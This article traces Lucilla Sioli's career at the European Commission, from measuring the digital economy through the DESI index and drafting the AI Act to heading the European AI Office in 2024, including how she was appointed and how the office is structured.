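# Lucilla Sioli: from Commission economist to head of the European AI Office

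## Economics training, entry into the Commission and the measurement of the digital economy

Lucilla Sioli is an economist and civil servant at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. She joined the Commission in 1997, worked for years on measuring Europe's digital economy, and then became director for AI and digital industry. Since 2024 she has led the European AI Office, a part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) and runs EU policy to promote AI.

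The post gained most of its power on 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate a model before its release, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, recalled in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August had been very cooperative, and found the new requests harder to answer than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

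### The Commission, its ranks and the AI Act

The Commission proposes EU laws and oversees how member states and companies apply them. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, decide whether the proposals become law. Twenty-seven politicians, one from each member state, lead the Commission as commissioners for five-year terms. Permanent officials work under them, usually entering through a competitive examination and staying when the commissioners leave. Sioli has spent her whole career as one of these officials, starting under the presidency of Jacques Santer.

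Commission officials work in departments, most of which are called directorates-general. Sioli's is DG CONNECT, also written DG CNECT, which handles digital policy. Departments are divided into directorates, which are divided into units. In an old DG CONNECT directory, *Who we are and what we do*, directorates have letters and units have numbers, so unit C1, "e-Infrastructure", belongs to Directorate C, "Excellence in Science". A head of unit runs one unit, while a director is responsible for several. The AI Office is at directorate level. In the CSIS interview *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), Sioli said it had six units.

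The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. General-purpose models have their own rules. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reproduces the legal definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality", meaning roughly that it can do many different tasks and that other companies can build it into their own products. Its provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the model may also present systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of the whole EU market, the provider must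 evaluate it, report incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

### Two doctorates and a gap in the record

Sioli holds two doctorates in economics, one from the University of Southampton in the United Kingdom and one from the Catholic University of Milan. Every official biography mentions both degrees and 1997, the year she joined the Commission, but most include little else about her early years. The *Lucilla Sioli* page of IHI, an EU health research partnership on whose governing board she sits, goes straight from 1997 to the AI Office, as does the three-sentence biography on the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Lucilla Sioli* page. The biographies don't give her thesis titles, the dates of her degrees or her first post in Brussels, and it is unclear whether either thesis concerned technology.

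Sioli has had at least one good opportunity to fill the gap, in an August 2025 interview with Laura Caroli of CSIS, a Washington think tank. Caroli opened with what she called a personal question, asking what path had led Sioli to the job. Sioli laughed, then explained that the AI Act had provided for an AI Office and that the Commission had set one up about a year earlier, and described its tasks. She did not mention economics, Southampton or what she had done since 1997.

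The slides for *The economic impact of ICT in Europe* list Sioli as "Head of Unit" in DG Information Society and Media, which later became DG CONNECT. The slides are undated, but their newest figures are from 2009, so Sioli was probably running a unit by about 2010, more than a decade after joining the Commission.

Sioli's slides begin with three ways information and communication technology (ICT) can raise output: investment in the technology, efficiency gains in the sector that produces it, and efficiency gains in the sectors that use it. Sioli credits ICT with half of the EU's productivity gains between 1995 and 2000, and notes that the ICT sector accounted for 5% of GDP but 20% of labour productivity growth between 2000 and 2005. Broadband networks reached 93% of the EU's population or households in 2009, but only 56% of households had a connection, and a third of Europeans had never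 used the internet. Europe was also behind Japan, South Korea and the United States in laying fibre to homes. On the closing slide, Sioli asks what Europe's "Digital Agenda" should be and lists answers that include competition in telecoms, faster broadband, and education in ICT skills.

A country can have a network without using it much, so a measure of how digital the country is has to cover skills, habits and what firms and governments do online, as well as cables. The index that Sioli's unit later published tries to do this.

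### Head of unit

Two biographies describe Sioli as a head of unit in DG CONNECT but give different unit names. SXSW's *Lucilla Sioli*, a speaker's page from the Texas festival, has "Digital Economy and Skills". Salzburg Global's *Lucilla Sioli*, last updated on 30 May 2018, has "European Semester and Knowledge Base". It describes that role in the present tense, probably a leftover from an older text, because the same page introduces Sioli as director for digital industry. The duties overlap so much that this looks like one unit that changed its name, perhaps when it took on digital skills, but neither page confirms this.

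Neither source gives a start or end date for the post. According to Salzburg Global, Sioli led digital skills policy from 2015. She had become a director by May 2018.

The unit's older work was monitoring. It published the *Digital Agenda Scoreboard*, a progress report on the Digital Agenda for Europe, the digital part of the EU's ten-year growth strategy, Europe 2020. The Digital Agenda had 101 policy actions in seven domains, and the second edition of the *Scoreboard* reports the progress of each. The unit also monitored individual countries for the European Semester, the yearly cycle in which the Commission reviews national economic plans and recommends changes.

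The unit managed the Digital Skills and Jobs Coalition, which brings governments, companies and training organisations together to teach people digital skills. It had previously managed a similar body, the Grand Coalition for Digital Jobs. A short PubAffairs Bruxelles profile of Silvia Merisio, one of the unit's policy officers, gives some idea of the daily work, which included studying how digitisation changes the labour market and the skills it requires, and designing practical measures in response. Because national governments run schools and training, the unit had little power to compel anyone and relied mostly on evidence and persuasion.

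The evidence came in two yearly publications. The Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI) gave every member state a score, and Europe's Digital Progress Report explained the scores country by country and recommended steps to improve them. In a 2016 text that EU Reporter carried, the Commission said the index was meant to help countries identify "areas requiring priority investments and action".

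### How the index worked

DESI is a composite index that combines many statistics into one number in four steps. The Commission released it in February 2015, using data mostly from 2013 and 2014 (infoDOCKET, *New Research Data*, 2015).

The European Commission's *Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI) 2019* (2019) describes its 34 indicators as relevant to Europe's "current digital policy mix". The Commission therefore first chooses indicators to suit its policy, and the index measures progress towards goals the Commission already has. The indicators fall into five dimensions: connectivity, human capital (digital skills), citizens' use of the internet, businesses' integration of digital technology, and digital public services. Each dimension has sub-dimensions, and codes such as "1a1" show an indicator's place in the hierarchy.

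The second step puts everything on one scale. A percentage of households and a monthly price in euros cannot go into the same sum, so the Commission sets a minimum and a maximum for each indicator and computes

rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The result runs from 0 to 1, with the scale reversed for prices, where lower is better. The European Commission's *DESI methodological note* (2021) lists these minima and maxima in a table. They affect the score because a narrow range works like a larger weight, though it does not appear in any table of weights. For example, Sioli's slides put the share of households with broadband at 56%. If the scale runs from 0% to 100%, the rescaled value is 0.56. If it runs from 50% to 100%, the value is 0.12, and each further percentage point of households adds twice as much to the score. (Both pairs of limits are illustrations, not the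 Commission's own.)

The European Commission's *Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI) 2020* (2020) has a section on estimating missing observations. The first edition had a related problem. In the Commission's *Structure of the Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI)* (2015), eight indicators have the same data for 2014 and 2015, so they could not show whether a country had improved or declined between those years.

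*What is the Digital Economy and Society Index?* (2016), a Commission question-and-answer sheet, lists the index's weights as 25% each for connectivity and human capital, 20% for businesses' use of technology, and 15% each for digital public services and citizens' use of the internet. The sub-dimensions and indicators within these areas have their own weights, and some indicators count double.

Finally, the Commission multiplies each dimension's score by its weight and adds the results, so a country with the top score in every dimension would score 1. Here is the calculation for two invented countries.

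| Dimension | Weight | Country A: score | Country A: points | Country B: score | Country B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| Human capital | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.130 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| Use of internet | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Integration of digital technology | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.070 | 0.45 | 0.090 |
| Digital public services | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
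| Total | 1.00 | | 0.470 | | 0.470 |

Both countries end up at 0.47, which was the actual EU average in 2015. Denmark led that year with 0.68 and Romania came last with 0.31.

### What the weights can distort

A and B have the same score but very different problems. A has good networks and skilled people who do little online, while in B people and public offices make heavy use of rather poor networks. The total hides this difference because, in a weighted sum, a high score in one dimension makes up for a low score in another. Researchers have long disagreed about weighting and aggregation. *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2018) reviews both at length, along with the robustness of the resulting rankings.

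If all five dimensions instead have the same weight, 20%, country A falls to 0.454 and country B rises to 0.490, although nothing has changed in either country. In the 2015 table, 0.490 is the score of Spain, in 12th place, and 0.454 lies between the Czech Republic in 17th and Latvia in 18th. These places are only a rough guide, because new weights would move every other country as well. The difference of 0.036 is also larger than the average rise in the EU during 2016, which was 0.028 according to EACCNY's *The Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI)*, a copy of the Commission's results page.

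The choice of weights matters most when countries have similar scores. In 2015 the ten countries from Luxembourg in 8th place to the Czech Republic in 17th lay within 0.07 of each other, so a climb of two places in that group may have been due to the choice of weights. The gap of 0.37 between Denmark and Romania is too large to be explained by small changes in the weights, and a country that beats another in all five dimensions will rank above it under any weights.

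The Commission answered such objections partly by explaining its weights. It said that connectivity and skills counted most because they are the foundations of a digital economy, and that business use came next because it is among the main drivers of growth. The 2016 sheet has no comparable reason for the two weights of 15%. The Commission also published an online tool that let users set their own weights and see how the scores changed. That was a fairly honest answer, since anyone could check how much a ranking depended on the weights. But the official ranking, which most newspapers print, still used the Commission's weights.

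The 2016 sheet attributes the weights to unnamed "European Commission experts". Sioli was responsible for publishing the index, but there is no record of how much of it she designed.

The index continued after Sioli left the unit, but its form changed. In 2021 the Commission cut the five dimensions to four, with 33 indicators, as the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2021) explains. A larger change came in 2023, when DESI became part of the yearly report on the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030. The European Commission's *DESI 2024 Methodological note* (2024) describes a dashboard that presents each indicator separately alongside the 2030 targets. By the time of the European Commission's *2026 DESI Methodological note* (2026), the "I" in DESI stood for "Indicators" rather than "Index".

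The Commission has published no overall ranking since 2023. It ties the new format to the 2030 programme and not to any complaint about weights, but without a total score there are no weights to dispute. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, now applies the old method to the newer indicators and publishes its own ranking.

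## Director for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry

Sioli became a director between November 2016 and March 2018, probably in late 2017 or early 2018. In November 2016 the Commission promoted Khalil Rouhana, until then Director for Digital Industry, to deputy director-general, according to Parlementaire Monitor's *European Commission appoints new Deputy Directors-General to three of its departments*. Photonics21's *Commission praises ‘outstanding’ PPP at European photonics summit*, dated 12 March 2018, calls Sioli the "new Director of Digital Industry". Photonics21 runs a partnership in which the Commission and companies plan research on light-based technology together. At its annual meeting, Sioli called the partnership "one of the best and most efficient" of its type.

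As a head of unit, Sioli had published scores and recommendations that governments were free to ignore. The directorate she later led distributed research funding and, within a few years, was also preparing binding law.

### The remit

According to an undated European Internet Forum biography that uses the earlier title "Digital Industry", Sioli was responsible for AI policy and for coordinating the EU's strategy for digitising industry. Her directorate also funded research in microelectronics, embedded software, photonics, robotics and AI, and ran partnerships with industry in these fields. By 2019, her SXSW biography gave the title as "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry". Since AI policy was already part of the job, the new name probably reflected the subject's growing importance more than any new duty.

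The strategy for industry dated from April 2016. The European Commission's *Digitising European Industry* (2017) says it aimed to help every business benefit from digital technology, whatever its sector, location or size, and estimates that digitisation could add more than €110 billion a year to industry's revenue by 2020. Sioli discussed progress at a closed roundtable, apparently in 2019. The invitation, Friends of Europe's *Digital Single Market*, gives the same €110 billion figure but expects it over the next five years. It also cites more than €50 billion in public and private capital since 2016, and says that many smaller companies and traditional sectors were still behind.

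Sioli later took on semiconductor policy. One 2022 biography, for an OECD event, doesn't mention it, while another from the same year, for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, lists it among her duties. The likely reason is the Chips Act, which the Commission proposed in February 2022 and became law in 2023. The act funds research and pilot production lines, makes it easier for governments to subsidise new kinds of chip factory, and has the Commission and member states monitor supply so that they can respond to shortages. A speaker's page from ISES, a semiconductor industry group, lists the Chips Act and the AI Act among Sioli's responsibilities, but there is no public account of what she did on the Chips Act.

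### From guidelines to a draft law

The Commission published its European Strategy on AI in April 2018, within weeks of Sioli's first documented appearance as director. For the time being, it decided against a separate law on AI. In May, Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT and Sioli's superior, told a parliamentary committee that the department planned no AI legislation before the Juncker Commission's term ended in autumn 2019 (Agence Europe, *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*).

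The Commission turned to ethics guidelines first. In June 2018 it appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI and, in 2020, a checklist for developers to assess their own systems. Experts can write guidelines much faster than the EU can pass a law, but companies don't have to follow them.

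National governments control much of the public money for investment and most of the schools, hospitals and public offices that might use AI, so the Commission agreed a Coordinated Plan with the member states in December 2018. It contained about 70 actions and encouraged each country to write its own AI strategy. In slides from April 2021, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Sioli gave three reasons why the Commission had already revised the plan. The pandemic recovery fund had brought new money, the technology had advanced, and it was time to go from "intention" to "action". The last reason suggests that much of the first plan had not been carried out.

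The Commission's position on legislation changed under Ursula von der Leyen, who succeeded Juncker as president in December 2019 and had promised to put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options, and then held a public consultation. The White Paper paired investment (an "ecosystem of excellence") with rules (an "ecosystem of trust") and outlined a risk-based approach. The Commission published the draft AI Act on 21 April 2021.

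Discrimination and unsafe products were already illegal when the Commission proposed the AI Act. *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a Commission slide deck on the proposal, accepts that the existing framework was solid, but lists features of AI that make it harder to enforce, including opacity, autonomy and unpredictability. For instance, someone whose job application a program rejects may suspect discrimination, but will struggle to prove it if nobody can explain how the program ranked the candidates. The single market was another reason for a new law. Sioli told CSIS in 2025 that the alternative might have been "27 AI Acts", one for each member state.

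### Regulating uses by their risk

The Commission then had to choose what the law would regulate. Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president who presented the proposal, said that it addressed "what AI is used for and how it is used" rather than the technology itself (Euronews (2021)). Sioli explained at a Università Cattolica event, apparently in spring 2024, that this was because the level of risk depends on the context (Berlucchi, *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*). The same image-recognition method can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and only a mistake about the tumours is likely to hurt anyone.

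Sioli presented the scheme at a webinar held by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, two days after the proposal came out. Her slides showed four levels.

| Level of risk | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Ban |
| High | Recruitment software, medical devices | Requirements and an assessment before sale |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal or none | Most other AI | No new duties |

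The proposal defined AI very broadly, covering older programs that follow hand-written rules as well as machine learning, so that new techniques would not make the law out of date. Such a broad definition is workable only if most of the systems it covers fall into the lowest risk level.

A system could be high-risk either as a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, such as a medical device or a machine, or because it belonged to one of eight listed fields, including education, employment, policing and border control. A company selling recruitment software, which was on the list, would have to use suitable training data, keep documentation and logs, tell customers how the system worked, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. If its assessment found that the software met these requirements, the company could sign a declaration, attach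 the CE mark already found on toys and electrical goods in Europe, and put the product on sale. It then had to keep monitoring the software and repeat the assessment after any substantial change. Employers using the software mainly had to follow the instructions, supervise the system and report serious incidents.

Fitting the AI rules into existing product law took several months, as Sioli and Viola (2021) recalled in an article for the Italian site Agenda Digitale. For some products, such as medical devices, EU law lays down general principles and leaves the technical solutions to standards or the manufacturer, while for cars and aircraft it contains very detailed rules. The Commission applied the AI rules directly to the first group, but for cars and aircraft it left them to later revisions of each sector's own laws. This avoided two competing sets of technical rules for the same car, but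 it delayed the AI requirements.

It is hard to tell how much of the AI Act's design was Sioli's own. Berlucchi, writing for Sioli's old university, credits her with leading the work on the Act under the political guidance of Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. But Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) names another official, Kilian Gross, as formerly in charge of developing and coordinating AI policy at DG CONNECT. Six days after Sioli's webinar, a third official gave a talk with the same title and nearly identical slides (Mazzini, 2021), so the slides were probably the department's. Sioli certainly managed the directorate responsible for AI policy, and she explained and defended the draft in public. The commissioners made the political decision to propose it.

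### Objections from industry and civil society

Companies worried that the rules would slow innovation. Nine days after the proposal, Sioli and Viola replied in an article that the Commission was regulating less than 10% of current AI applications, and that even these had only five requirements to meet. They pointed to about €1 billion a year in EU funding and to "sandboxes", in which start-ups can try out products under a regulator's supervision. They also argued that the law would help the market because people who trust AI will buy more of it, and a start-up that follows the rules will have an advantage abroad. Both signed the article, so the wording may be Viola's as much as Sioli's.

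The 10% was an estimate. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the Commission's own assessment put high-risk uses at no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications, partly to answer the charge of overregulation. Sioli was still using a similar number in 2025, when she told CSIS that 90% of the AI market was unregulated. The share of applications is a poor guide to cost, though, because it counts a spam filter and a cancer scanner equally. The high-risk list included recruitment, education and essential services such as credit, where many companies hoped to sell AI. The argument about trust is plausible, but Sioli and Viola offered no evidence for it.

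Sioli addressed the burden on companies with high-risk AI systems most directly in Science|Business' *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act, says UN adviser*, an article that may date from after her move to the AI Office. She said that companies mostly have to "document what they are doing", as any serious data scientist would anyway. That fairly describes part of the work, but her own 2021 slides also list a quality management system, registration in an EU database and monitoring after sale. These are a bigger burden for a ten-person start-up than for a large manufacturer that already has a compliance department.

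In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers supports regulating by risk but finds that important provisions of the Act are not really based on it. He would correct this through how the EU implements the law.

Civil society groups mostly thought the draft too weak, above all on surveillance. It banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims of crime, prevent terrorism or threats to life, or pursue suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance. Sioli and Viola called this a balance between people who wanted more AI for security and "those who wanted to ban it altogether". They added that national parliaments could be stricter. They also rejected the claim that the text failed to prohibit mass surveillance, arguing that data protection law and many constitutions already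 prohibit it.

That reply only partly answers the objection. If the prohibition comes from other laws, the critics were right that it was not in the AI Act itself. The ban also covered only live identification. Police could still legally run recorded footage through the same software afterwards, although it would count as a high-risk system. Sioli and Viola also assured readers that high-risk applications would face "third party control", but according to the Commission's slides, most providers of stand-alone systems, except biometric ones, could assess their own. Sioli told CSIS in 2025 that it was mostly self-assessment.

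She met some of the critics in person at a conference panel, *Making sense of Europe’s legislative framework*, which covered the definition of "high-risk" and the enforcement of the law. The other panelists included Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament.

### Adding general-purpose models

A gap in the scheme became obvious only later. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT can write a poem, screen job applications or answer medical questions, so it can't be classified by a single use. If the law regulates only uses, the duties fall on the company that builds a recruitment tool on the model, even though that company cannot inspect the training data or change how the model works. The model's developer can do both but may have no duties.

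Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, drew attention to the AI Act's proposed exclusion of general-purpose AI at a parliamentary hearing in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* reports that she also raised the exclusion of AI in research and development, which Sioli later cited as proof that the Act was friendly to innovation. Most legislators turned to general-purpose AI later. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023, and Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023) concluded that the draft already needed revision.

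The Council added some provisions on general-purpose AI to its version of the law in December 2022. Parliament's version, adopted on 14 June 2023, had rules for generative AI and for foundation models, a term that then meant much the same as general-purpose models (Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023)). Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a final text in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that also include the Commission.

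Spain, which held the Council's presidency, suggested tiers, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy rejected this in November (Agence Europe, *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*) and preferred codes of conduct without sanctions (Euractiv, 2023). France and Germany each had a start-up building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and DigitalEurope, an industry association, warned that the Act could regulate European start-ups "out of existence" (ITPro, *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*). On the other side, Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that experts and the public were concerned that lobbying would weaken the law.

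The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that a failure to agree could delay the Act considerably or even prevent its adoption. Sioli's part in drafting the compromise is not public. The negotiators reached a deal in December. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

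The final law sets basic duties, from which open-source models are partly exempt, and extra duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold depends on the size of the training run, regardless of how the model is later used, so for these models the EU gave up the principle Vestager had announced in 2021. It kept the idea that greater risk should bring stricter duties, but used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of risk.

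### Early 2024: rules and competitiveness

Once the political deal was done, Sioli talked increasingly about whether Europe could build such models itself. She addressed the European Robotics Forum remotely because she was needed in Parliament for the AI Act, van der Hoeven reported in *European Commission’s Lucilla Sioli Discusses Strategy for AI-Powered Robotics at ERF*. The article is undated, but it covers measures that the Commission announced in January 2024, so this was probably the March 2024 forum, held the week Parliament passed the Act. Sioli told robotics researchers that generative AI could change how engineers design and use robots. She described plans to give start-ups access to European supercomputers and invited the audience to join a group that would draw up a technological roadmap for generative AI.

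At the Università Cattolica she admitted that writing the law had been "very complicated", because protecting people's rights can conflict with having the newest technology available. She said generative AI came from the United States, and if Europeans could not develop similar models, "we will depend on those provided by others", with risks for data and culture. Her remedy was public computing power, such as the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, which the EU and member states pay for together. Daniele Bellasio, a newspaper editor on the same panel, said investment in generative AI was about $37 billion in 2024. Sioli told the robotics forum that the Commission's own spending on AI and robotics had passed the €1 billion a year it first committed.

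## The 2024 appointment as head of the European AI Office

The January 2024 package that promised start-ups access to European supercomputers also contained a decision to create an AI Office. Thierry Breton signed the decision on 24 January, before Parliament had voted on the final AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), preparations for the law had to start as soon as possible. The decision therefore took effect on 21 February, months before the Act did.

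The office's regulatory work included developing tests for general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks, investigating possible infringements, drafting guidance and encouraging codes of practice. The office was also to promote the use of AI in Europe, work with start-ups and take part in international cooperation. It would help prepare decisions on infringements, but the Commission would take them.

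The decision placed the office inside DG CNECT, under that department's annual management plan. It did not mention a head, so it set no rank, expertise requirement or selection procedure for the role. It provided no new posts for officials, who had to come from the department's existing staff. Money for other staff would come from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital projects.

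Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute the budget and wanted assurance that the AI Office would have enough staff, according to minutes described by Kroet (2024) in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget. It planned for about 100 staff, 20 of them transferred from within the Commission and 80 from elsewhere.

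### The MEPs' question and the two names

In March the Commission told Euronews that it would look for a head only once the AI Act was fully adopted, probably in May, and that "commission procedures will apply", which left the method of appointment open. Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission to look for head of AI Office* that two policy units in DG CONNECT, A1 and A2, were doing the office's work in the meantime under their existing managers. Both units were in Sioli's directorate, so she was responsible for much of the work before a head was appointed.

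The same article named Sioli and Dragoș Tudorache as possible heads. Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, had pressed for an EU-level AI office during the negotiations. He would also soon be available, since he was not standing for re-election in June.

On 11 April three other MEPs put a priority question to the Commission. They were Kim van Sparrentak, a Green; Svenja Hahn, a liberal from Tudorache's group; and Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat. In *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024), they asked for an "international expert in the field" with a proven record and a deep understanding of both AI technology and AI governance. They also wanted someone who could coordinate many interested parties, withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts", and run a workplace that would attract and keep talented people.

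They asked how the Commission would select the best candidate, how it would attract people with international expertise, and whether candidates would appear at public hearings in Parliament. No reply from the Commission has come to light, and press reports of the appointment do not mention a hearing.

By mid-May the press was covering the office's lack of a head. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* called the office "understaffed and leaderless" and noted that the Commission had identified 64 deliverables for it. Roberto Viola, Sioli's director-general, would not discuss the selection, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024).

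### From 15 May to 16 June

At the European Business Summit on 15 May, Sioli said she expected the Commission to make an official announcement "in the next couple of weeks", and added that the College of Commissioners had to approve the internal restructuring. But European elections were due on 6–9 June, and EU officials told Euronews that it might not be clear who would head the office until after the summer. Kroet also reported, in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*, that the Commission had said earlier it would begin looking for candidates once the Act had appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

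The Commission announced the new structure on 29 May, exactly two weeks after Sioli's remark. In *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, Kroet wrote that approval had come sooner than people had claimed, "including from Sioli herself". This is hard to reconcile with the remark Kroet had quoted earlier, which proved accurate. Perhaps Sioli had been more cautious on another occasion, or Kroet had taken her mention of the College's approval as a warning of delay.

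The European Commission's press release that day, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, refers to "the Head of the AI Office" without giving a name. Sioli's name appears in that day's news coverage, including *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance* (Brandstätter and Hersey, 2024), which adds that existing staff were already doing the office's work. The changes took effect on 16 June.

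### Two ways to choose a head

The Commission could either create a new senior post and hold an open selection for it, or turn an existing directorate into the AI Office and leave its director in charge.

In an open selection under Article 29 of the EU's Staff Regulations, the Commission publishes the vacancy and assesses the applicants before the commissioners make the appointment. Internal rules the Commission adopted in 2004 require a preselection board of at least three people, all at least as senior as the vacant post and one from another department. Union Syndicale Bruxelles' *Court quashes appointment of Principal Legal Adviser* (2026), a staff union newsletter article, describes one such selection. The Commission advertised the legal post in May 2022, and eight people applied. A panel interviewed all eight, and the three with the highest scores went on to tests at an assessment centre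 and an interview with the Consultative Committee on Appointments. A court later annulled the appointment because the Commission's president had unlawfully delegated an interview.

Reorganising a directorate is much simpler. The commissioners approve a new structure, and if a manager has to change posts, Article 7 of the same regulations allows a transfer "in the interest of the service". The European Commission defended such transfers in a dispute over the 2018 appointment of its secretary-general with the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission counted 49 transfers at director-general level or equivalent under the commissioners then in office and 59 under their predecessors. The European Parliament's study *Appointment procedures in the EU institutions* (2019), prompted by the Ombudsman's findings of maladministration in that case, recommended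 amending both articles to make them clearer and harder to misapply.

The evidence points strongly to a reorganisation. Sioli had spoken of an "internal restructuring", and Table.Media reported on 30 May that the Commission was restructuring "Department A" of DG CNECT, with Sioli taking over the new office. Ministers gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May and the Commission announced the office eight days later, which left no time for interviews, an assessment centre and a committee. The Commission had also said it would start looking for candidates only after the Act appeared in the Official Journal. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* noted that this had still not happened in mid-June. None of the reports mentions a vacancy notice. It is unclear whether Sioli needed a formal transfer under Article 7 or kept her post under a new name.

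Speed was the best argument for making the appointment this way. Guidelines on the Act's bans were due six months after the law entered into force, and codes of practice for general-purpose models after nine. A selection that began in July would have run into the change of commissioners in the autumn. The lead scientific adviser's post gives some idea of how long an outside search could have taken. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission advertised the post in late 2024 and received "dozens of applications", but had still not filled it in May 2025.

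Sioli may well have been the best person available, but without an open selection the Commission had no other candidates to compare her with and could not show this. The MEPs had asked how it would find the best person. A public vacancy might also have attracted people nobody in Brussels had thought of.

### An outside expert or an experienced official?

Sioli easily met part of the MEPs' profile. She had managed AI policy for about six years, through the drafting and negotiation of the Act, and had coordinated governments, companies and researchers for longer. She was also well known in the field, at least in Europe. She was weaker on technology. Her directorate had funded research in AI and robotics, but she was an economist, and there is no sign that she had built or tested an AI model.

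We can infer less from her record about how she would respond to lobbying. Sioli had defended the draft Act against complaints from industry, but she had also worked in partnership with industry for years and was responsible for helping it grow. An outsider would also have had to both regulate industry and help it grow, because the January decision gave the office both jobs. The decision also put the office inside an ordinary Commission department, so any head would have had superiors who could overrule them.

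A few months later, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made the case for outside scientists in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They were writing about the lead scientific adviser, but their point that strong technical people want to work for someone who understands their work applies to the head as well. They pointed out that in under three months, Britain's AI Safety Institute had hired staff with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety, though that post is closer to running one of the units under Sioli than to her own job.

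Such a person would have been hard to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's later job advertisements, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn seven figures. A director's salary would have been higher, though probably still far below what a leading AI company paid. The article also says that staff must be EU citizens. The Commission can make exceptions, but in its last prominent attempt, in 2023, it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from Emmanuel Macron.

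Tudorache, the only other person widely discussed in the press, was not the scientist the MEPs had described either. Like Sioli, he had worked on the Act, in his case in Parliament, and he knew it at least as well as she did. He had more political influence than Sioli but had not spent decades inside the Commission.

The case for appointing an official as head seems stronger. Much of the first year's work was guidelines, codes and coordination with 27 governments, and a newcomer would have had to learn the Act and the Commission's procedures while the deadlines approached. But model evaluation also needed scientists with real authority. The Commission recognised this and planned for the office to work "under the guidance of a Lead Scientific Adviser". An adviser could make up for a head without a technical background, but the adviser's post was vacant in June 2024.

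### The office in June 2024

The press release described five units and two advisers. Agence Europe published the names of the unit heads on 17 June.

| Unit or post | Main work | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Uniform application of the Act, investigations, sanctions | Kilian Gross |
| AI Safety | Systemic risks, evaluation and testing of models | Vacant |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research funding and support for European models | Cécile Huet |
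| AI for Societal Good | International projects, such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | EU strategy, investment trends, help for companies adopting AI | Małgorzata Nikowska |
| Lead Scientific Adviser | Scientific quality of model evaluation | Vacant |
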